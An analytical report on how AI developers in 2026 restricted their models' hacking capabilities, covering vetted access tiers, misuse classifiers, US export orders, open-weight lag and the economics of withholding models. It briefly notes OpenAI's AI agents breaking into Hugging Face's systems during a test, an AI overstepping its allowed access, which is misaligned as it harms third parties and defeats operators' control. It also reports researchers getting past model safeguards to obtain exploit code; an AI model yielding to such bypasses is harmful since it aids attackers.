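*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses mid-2025 figures to assess which AI developers could survive a $20 billion bill, about the most that commercial insurers might cover. It finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, while many start-ups plausibly could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were in between because they might have been able to raise the money from investors. These findings would change if the disaster were larger.

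A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such rules can make companies more careful but may also shut out smaller ones that ought to operate. In AI, these rules would probably leave fewer sellers.

The number of sellers can still affect the top tier through the risk of bankruptcy. A bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its assets, and a monopolist usually has more to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from lawsuits can take more care than is efficient. Those that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor sales take too little, because spending on safety makes that kind of bankruptcy more likely. Strong competition could push a developer into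 the second group. Studies in other industries find less safe products or more workplace injuries at companies in financial trouble, but those companies may simply have lacked the cash to spend on safety, whether or not they weighed the risk of bankruptcy.

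## What did AI developers do with their most dangerous capabilities in 2026?

By early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sold their best general-purpose models to anyone who paid, with safeguards against their use for hacking. Each also reserved a version with fewer safeguards for customers it had vetted, and none had sold its strongest hacking abilities to the public. In the spring, the public waited about nine weeks for a model of the class that vetted customers already had, but every later wait was under a month.

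### April: forty organisations or thousands of defenders

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a partnership with companies that defend computer networks or run critical software. Anthropic warned that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely. About 40 organisations got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

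A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) also announced that the company would expand its vetting programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

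OpenAI started Trusted Access in February, two months before Anthropic's Glasswing, so it did not get the idea of vetting from its rival. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presents GPT-5.4-Cyber as OpenAI's answer to Anthropic, and competition may have influenced how many people OpenAI admitted.

Comparing 40 organisations with thousands of defenders also exaggerates the difference between the two companies, because most people in OpenAI's programme got existing models that interrupted security work less often. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

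Some government cyberdefenders had to wait for access. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government institutes that test AI models, but in April it was not yet offering the model to US agencies for their own use. According to people familiar with the matter, CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, got full access to Mythos Preview only around June 10, two months after the first partners (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

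### Selling a model without its hacking skills

In May OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to some defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what each level of access allowed with a known flaw in web software. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for code that exploited the flaw, the system flagged the chat or offered safer help. A verified defender got the code, which can be used to check that a fix works, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would help run it against a live website.

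OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking. The highest level of access therefore mainly gave customers fewer restrictions rather than more hacking skill.

Anthropic made a similar split on June 9, when it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations for signs of misuse and pass flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8.

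More than 95% of early sessions involved no such fallback, but even a low fallback rate can affect many honest users. Suppose 4% of a million sessions trigger a classifier and one session in 10,000 is malicious. If the classifier catches all 100 malicious sessions, it also interrupts 39,900 harmless ones.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many such errors. It set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

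The classifiers held up well in tests before the launch. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would unlock a wide range of forbidden answers, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks that universal jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. The company therefore keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy hurts it with customers.

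A vetted tier requires checking users as well as their requests. OpenAI verifies individuals' identities automatically, while companies apply through an account representative. From June it required individuals with access to the most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, because a criminal who steals a vetted account gets its owner's access.

### June and July: the government decides who may buy

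Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to it or to Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

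The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5.

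Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but some outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis. Anthropic said the government had described its evidence only verbally. If weaker models could do the same things, the Amazon report showed that Fable's safeguards could fail, but not that the failure had helped attackers.

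On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model, to only about 20 customers at the government's request. Officials approved each customer individually, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI objected that this process should not become "the long-term default". Congresswoman Lori Trahan complained that officials were choosing who got access with no law, process or oversight, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

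The government also let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to some American organisations that day. It kept Fable 5 off the market for another five days.

Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9, after the administration approved a broad release. Both companies had wanted to sell their models sooner, so neither delay shows what a developer would do under competition alone.

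### August: OpenAI delays Astra

OpenAI then delayed a model on its own initiative. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

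OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, citing the model's cyber capabilities. Its own rules required it to have suitable safeguards before going further. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI slowed the development of Astra, its best model, as well as its sale, because it was worried about how the model itself might behave as well as how customers might use it. During an earlier hacking test, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security and delayed some larger training runs for future versions until late August.

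On August 10 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for security defenders, with two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers that screen requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for specialised security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

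| Version | Who could use it | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | anyone who paid | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | vetted defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | vetted specialists | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | vetted specialists | 95.0% |

Blue makes so little difference in this test because Sol itself is trained to refuse such requests, and removing the classifiers does not change that training. Blue is meant to help with more routine defensive work that the classifiers wrongly block, which this test does not cover.

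The test also measures willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model Red customers got, would attempt far more, but it was not better at everything. In another OpenAI test, turning a known flaw in browser software into a full attack, Sol with Blue access outperformed it under the standard step limit. GPT-5.6-Cyber also did worse at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter reports.

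The expansion followed complaints from defenders. Many had found that all the leading developers' models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, and some had complained to OpenAI that even GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too much. OpenAI also let companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build the models into their own security products and services. A small hospital that would struggle to pass a check itself could then buy protection from a company that had passed.

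### September to November: early access for defenders

OpenAI confirmed on September 1 that Astra was its first Critical model, and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring were supposed to stop the attempts that Astra didn't refuse.

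OpenAI released Astra in stages. On September 3 it gave the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Notebookcheck reports that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan got it a day later, but only in OpenAI's tools for longer jobs and programming, not in ordinary chat. By the following week, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* listed the model as available to developers who pay by the token.

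OpenAI gave Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to give them to Daybreak Blue customers next. It warned everyone else that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If the safeguards flagged an action, ChatGPT users could review it and continue, but for developers who paid by the token, the task would stop.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the delay. It had not given an earlier release date, so it is unclear how much time the safety work added. Its staff had been using the model for weeks before the launch.

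In July, Google offered its security model Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners, according to *Google is launching three new AI models* (Tolomia, 2026). On September 2, it launched the Fairwind Program, with a newer version of that model and more than 650 partners. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), partners may give access only to their own security staff and must protect their accounts with more than a password.

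Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. Google soon applied this approach to entire general-purpose models. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that around the start of October, Google gave trusted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without its hacking safeguards and promised everyone else access later. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a software directory listing, developers could use Argon by October 29.

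Google then did the same with its stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Selected defenders had access from October 28, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10. For those 13 days, ordinary customers could not buy Google's best announced model. A version with fewer safeguards remained available only through Fairwind, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026).

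A head start gives defenders time to fix flaws before criminals can try to get around the public version's safeguards. It helps less if a rival already sells an equally capable model. It also can't replace vetting users of the version without safeguards, because new software keeps introducing new flaws.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on the same day in November, so vetted customers got no early access. By then security teams and life scientists could also apply for access through separate verification programmes.

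Anthropic's programme for security teams also covers its cheaper models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's test scores suggest a reason: if it had protected only its most expensive model, it would have been selling everyone hacking abilities that it had recently reserved for vetted customers. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a test of hacking scenarios, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a restricted model from about two months earlier.

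### How long, how many and how soon

The table shows how long the public waited for each model after vetted or government-approved customers got it.

| Model | Limited release | General release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | early April | June 9 | about nine weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | from September 4 | one day to about a week |
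| Gemini 4 Argon | about October 1 | by October 29 | four weeks at most |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | November 10 | 13 days |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 9 | November 9 | none |

These waits are for versions with safeguards. Customers who want Anthropic's strongest hacking abilities without being vetted have been waiting since April. The first row also compares two different models, although Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

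The number of vetted customers grew. Anthropic announced that it was adding roughly 150 organisations to the 40 or so in Glasswing, bringing the total to about 190 if none left. Fairwind launched with over 650 partners. But Fairwind partners in September got a specialised version of one of Google's smaller models, while Glasswing partners got the best model Anthropic had released, so the larger programme did not necessarily provide more capability.

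Companies rarely publish results on the same hacking tests, so it is harder to say how quickly rivals matched each other's abilities. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on finding flaws in C and C++ code, higher than Mythos 5, according to SC Media. Mythos 5 had come out about 12 weeks earlier. Finding flaws in two programming languages is only part of hacking, so Mythos 5 may have kept its lead at other hacking tasks.

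OpenAI's models also improved quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5, released in late April, completed a simulated 32-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and that GPT-5.6 Sol completed it in seven of ten about two months later. The exact rates are uncertain with so few attempts, but general-purpose models were evidently getting much better at hacking, and any lead may last only a few months.

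### Did competition cause the pattern?

Competition probably helped widen the vetted tiers. Security firms value the restricted versions highly, and if a developer turns them away or its model refuses too much of their work, they can go to another supplier. OpenAI advertised how many defenders it would admit and how few of their requests its new model refused. Anthropic moved from choosing partners to accepting applications.

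Despite competition, none of the three companies offered its restricted version to everyone. As in the earlier example with 30 security firms, ordinary customers would probably pay little extra for the hacking skill but a lot for the rest of the model. This helps explain why the companies began selling the rest to everyone so quickly.

But government pressure could explain much of this record. An executive order of June 2 set up voluntary vetting of advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, and no later wait in the table was longer than that. Google was taking part in this process when it restricted Carbon, according to TrustList. Anthropic said in June that it would expand access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the government. The order can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, though, because the order had not yet been issued.

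Better safeguards may also have shortened the waits. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. Once a company has working classifiers, it can adapt them for the next model, so it would probably release that model sooner even without rivals.

Concern for its reputation can also make a developer more cautious or less open about risks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had a strong reason to look careful with Astra. But David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, blamed Anthropic's warnings about Mythos for alarming Washington. A developer that expects such a reaction might say less about how dangerous its next model is.

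There are too few cases to separate these explanations. The record covers three American companies and about six releases in eight months, all after Anthropic's warnings had caught the government's attention. Anthropic came closest to a monopoly in April, when it may have had a clear lead in hacking. It gave only about 40 organisations access to its model at that point and made the public wait longer than for any later model, as one would expect if a secure lead makes it easier to withhold a model. But its safeguards were also least ready in April, which could also explain the restrictions.

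## Can a developer keep a restriction once rivals catch up?

A developer can keep refusing customers after a rival starts selling the same capability, but this prevents little harm because dangerous customers can buy from the rival. The restriction may still have been worthwhile if defenders made good use of the time before the rival caught up. After that, it can prevent much harm only if something restrains rivals too.

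### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers have each built a model with the same dangerous hacking skill. Each can sell the skill to everyone or restrict it, and we assume that restricting it earns nothing. If only one sells, it earns 10 and is held responsible for 15 of harm, in court or through its reputation. If both sell, each earns 6 and is held responsible for 3 of harm.

| A developer's gain | If the rival restricts | If the rival sells |
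|---|---|---|
| From selling | 10 − 15 = −5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| From restricting | 0 | 0 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so there are two stable outcomes: both restrict, or both sell. In either case, neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose one seller leads to 15 units of harm and two sellers lead to 18. Once a rival sells, a developer that holds back prevents 3 units rather than 15, because most misusers would already have the skill from the rival. If each seller answers only for the harm it adds, each answers for 3 units and nobody answers for the other 12.

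Which outcome occurs can depend on what each developer expects the other to do. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will sell, selling loses 1 on average, so it restricts. Above 62.5%, selling is the better choice. A believable rumour of a rival's launch could therefore end a restriction before the rival has sold anything. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

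If a lone seller would earn 20 instead of 10, selling alone would bring a net gain of 5. Each developer would then sell regardless of what the other does, and the only stable outcome would be for both to sell. This happens whenever a lone seller would earn more than 15, the amount of the harm. A dangerous skill that most businesses wanted would therefore be harder to withhold than hacking, for which most would pay little extra.

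Threatening to retaliate doesn't keep developers to a bargain here, although it can sometimes work between companies that deal with each other repeatedly. A developer that broke the bargain would gain 5 at first and 3 in every later round, whereas keeping it would earn nothing.

A rival that isn't accountable for harm sells in either version of the game, and one such rival is enough to undermine the restriction. But if that rival gives its model away, as makers of open-weight models do, the careful developer may earn much less than 6 by selling too. If it would earn only 2, less than the 3 of harm it would add, it keeps restricting, even though the free model has removed most of the restriction's benefit.

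A rival partly caught up in the autumn of 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, can build complete cyberattacks by itself, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could in April. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still kept their restricted versions into December. By then they had stronger models to protect, so GLM-5.3 was not a full substitute.

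### How far behind are open-weight models?

How long a restriction can work depends most on open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove these models' safeguards, and that a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

On December 3, 2026, Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag about twice as long for cybersecurity. Both estimates take the best open-weight model's score and look back to when closed models reached a similar one, but they score models on different things.

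Raschka uses an index of general ability and compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

Barry's figure comes from Epoch AI and is based on an index of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, which the public could not buy, scored 165. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

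Barry's figure, like Raschka's, includes the time since the open-weight model came out. Neither is a forecast of how soon an open-weight model will match today's best closed one. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, the leading closed models were already 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3 in October.

Other estimates of the lag depend on the tests used. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, which would make open-weight models look closer than they are.

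| Source | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

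A model can be close behind in general ability and far behind in hacking. By Raschka's measure, the Chinese model Kimi K3 launched 95 days behind. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% on cyberattack tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. By contrast, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 level with a February 2026 model in cybersecurity but only with a December 2025 model overall.

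Open-weight models' lag in hacking may be shrinking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026. The lower figure comes from short tasks and the higher one from long attacks on simulated networks with no active defenders. AISI considers the higher figure weaker evidence because it had few such networks. It also warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models can match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

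For a restriction on hacking, the cybersecurity lag is the relevant one, and it suggests that a restriction buys months rather than years.

### What the extra months are worth

If defenders can fix a tenth of the remaining flaws in important software each month, a three-month head start lets them fix 27% before attackers get a comparable model, and a six-month head start lets them fix 47%. At only 2% a month, they fix 11% in six months.

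Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it odd that so few flaws had been fixed, and criticises Anthropic for not releasing details. When Anthropic published the figures, it said that the count came early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before anyone publishes a flaw, and that the count probably missed some fixes. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

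Fixes come faster when companies repair their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers also used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so some of the benefit did not depend on withholding the best model.

A head start also matters less if attackers would have done little with the model. In early October the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because little seemed to have changed since GLM-5.3 came out. "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it.

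Lambert also describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox months earlier but had not found them all. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the website, so finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

Z.ai also gave defenders a head start, though a much shorter one. It gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

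### What happened to satellite images, encryption and GPS?

Governments have restricted other products that are useful to both civilians and attackers. Because the sellers did not choose these restrictions, the cases show how foreign supply affects a restriction, but not whether a company would keep one voluntarily.

American satellite companies long had to sell the public blurrier images than their cameras took. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could capture details 0.41 metres across, but most customers could buy images only at 0.5 metres. In 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to let DigitalGlobe sell images as sharp as 0.25 metres. Its main European competitor was still selling 0.5-metre images, so the government relaxed the limit before foreign companies had matched the best American images.

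The US Commerce Department's 2020 rule, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, ties restrictions to what others sell. If a satellite's images are substantially the same as those available from foreign sources, its owner faces few restrictions. If only other American companies sell such images, the government can also order temporary limits on taking or selling them. If nobody else sells such images yet, it can add special conditions, normally for no more than three years. In 2023 the government lifted dozens of these conditions.

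Foreign supply does not lift a limit until officials acknowledge that supply. A 1996 law bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those already on the market. Foreign companies had sold images sharper than the 2-metre limit for years, but the limit stayed in place until 2020, when the Commerce Department found that 0.4-metre images were readily available abroad.

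The US government refused to lift its limits on encryption exports just because similar products were available abroad. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export only "export-grade" software, which scrambled messages with short keys that were easier to guess. Netscape's browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try, and in 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days.

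President Clinton declared in Executive Order 13026 (1996) that exporting encryption products could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review.

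Foreign competition was a major argument for the change, but not the only one. Online shopping needed secure connections, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the restrictions on publishing encryption code, though it later agreed to rehear the case. In 2015, years after the policy changed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak export-grade keys.

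Foreign supply seems to have mattered least for GPS. Until May 2000, the US military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. Russia did not degrade the signal of its rival system, but that system had lost many of its satellites by then, and Europe's was still being planned. The US Coast Guard was already broadcasting corrections that removed most of the error near American coasts.

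When he announced the change, Clinton said that ending the degradation would have minimal impact on national security. The military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region instead. The government also wanted GPS to become the world standard, so future competition may have played a part. But the clearest reason in the official record is that the military now had a more precise restriction. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026 was similar, because blocking dangerous answers let the company sell the model's other capabilities.

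### Making every seller pay

Liability could keep a restriction in place if it raised what a developer pays when its rivals also sell. In the original game, two sellers cause 18 of harm, but each is liable for only 3. If courts divided the whole harm equally, each would pay 9. A developer that sold alongside its rival would then lose 3, so both would restrict.

Courts have occasionally divided liability for harm in a similar way. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug could not prove which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them seek damages from the drug's manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

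The weakness of this approach is that some sellers may be beyond a court's reach. If a foreign rival keeps selling, an American developer that stays out of the market to avoid paying 9 in damages prevents only 3 of harm. Honest customers may then have to use the rival's model, which may have weaker safeguards. Sharing out damages would also put a small developer at heavy risk if it sold a carefully protected model alongside careless competitors.

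### Government review before release

A mandatory review makes all the developers it covers wait, so none of them loses customers to another by being careful. The penalty for skipping the review has to be large enough to deter a developer whether or not its rival sells. In the version of the game where a lone seller earns 20, a penalty of 6 does this. With a penalty of 4, a developer does better by 1 than if it restricted when it sells alone, but worse by 1 when its rival also sells. One developer then sells while the other holds back, so the penalty creates a monopoly.

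The American review process of June 2026 was voluntary. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the threshold for which models the process covers is classified. Without a shared standard, each company also has to negotiate with the government alone. A company that needs government contracts can hardly refuse to take part, and its status as a trusted partner may give it an advantage over competitors. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model.

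Restricting access by nationality may also push foreign customers toward rivals. After the June export order cut off Anthropic's newest models, RUSI warned that foreign customers might turn to open-weight models and foreign governments might try to build their own. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the order. That was almost certainly too soon for the order to have caused the release, but it gave foreign customers an alternative almost immediately.

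A government could try to close this gap by banning open-weight models, but it could not easily stop people from downloading them abroad. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would also hurt defenders who cannot get into a vetted tier. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams.

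The government could adopt a more limited review, modelled on the 2020 satellite rule. It would restrict a dangerous skill only while nobody outside its control supplied it, and the restriction would expire unless officials renewed it. This would answer some of the complaints about secrecy and favouritism. But AI skills are harder to compare than the sharpness of satellite images, which can be measured in metres. GLM-5.3, for example, beat Fable 5 on one hacking test and lost to it on another. American restrictions would also end once the least careful foreign supplier offered the same skill.

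### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these requires a company to withhold a model.

Audits could still help in the original game, where each developer restricts if it expects the other to, because an auditor could confirm that a rival was checking its customers. But if a lone seller would earn 20, a developer has reason to sell even when it knows its rival is holding back.

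*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Binding rules would be harder to abandon under competitive pressure, but smaller developers might struggle to afford compliance if the rules kept the standards that six large companies had accepted. Chinese developers, including Z.ai, did not sign the accord and are not bound by it.

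### Agreements between developers

Developers could also agree to restrict a dangerous skill. In the original game, they would only need to reassure each other, since neither gains by selling alone. If a lone seller would earn 20, each would gain by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would need penalties. Either way, the companies would earn more if both sold, so they would need another reason to agree, such as concern about harm for which no one is held responsible.

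Agreements between competitors to limit what they sell are suspect under American antitrust law because they can usually raise prices. A safety argument may not protect AI developers that make such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Developers that agreed to share test results or report attacks would face less legal risk than developers that agreed not to sell.

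It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive when developers withhold a model, because companies also withhold harmless products. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, notes that AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, held back the answering machine and the speakerphone for fear that they would hurt its business. A group of AI developers could likewise call a model dangerous when they mainly wanted to protect their existing sales. If every developer in the group refused to supply small security companies, those companies would have no other supplier.

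Government involvement can reduce the legal risk. The Defense Production Act lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. Officials could limit such an agreement to a named skill, require members to admit qualified defenders and end it when open-weight models caught up. These limits would make abuse less likely, but officials would be helping the largest companies coordinate, and a new competitor might have to accept terms it had no part in writing.

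Rivalry can also loosen a restriction without ending it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted defenders, to be more capable and more permissive. If developers agreed only on who may buy, they could still compete in this way on how much their models will do for buyers.
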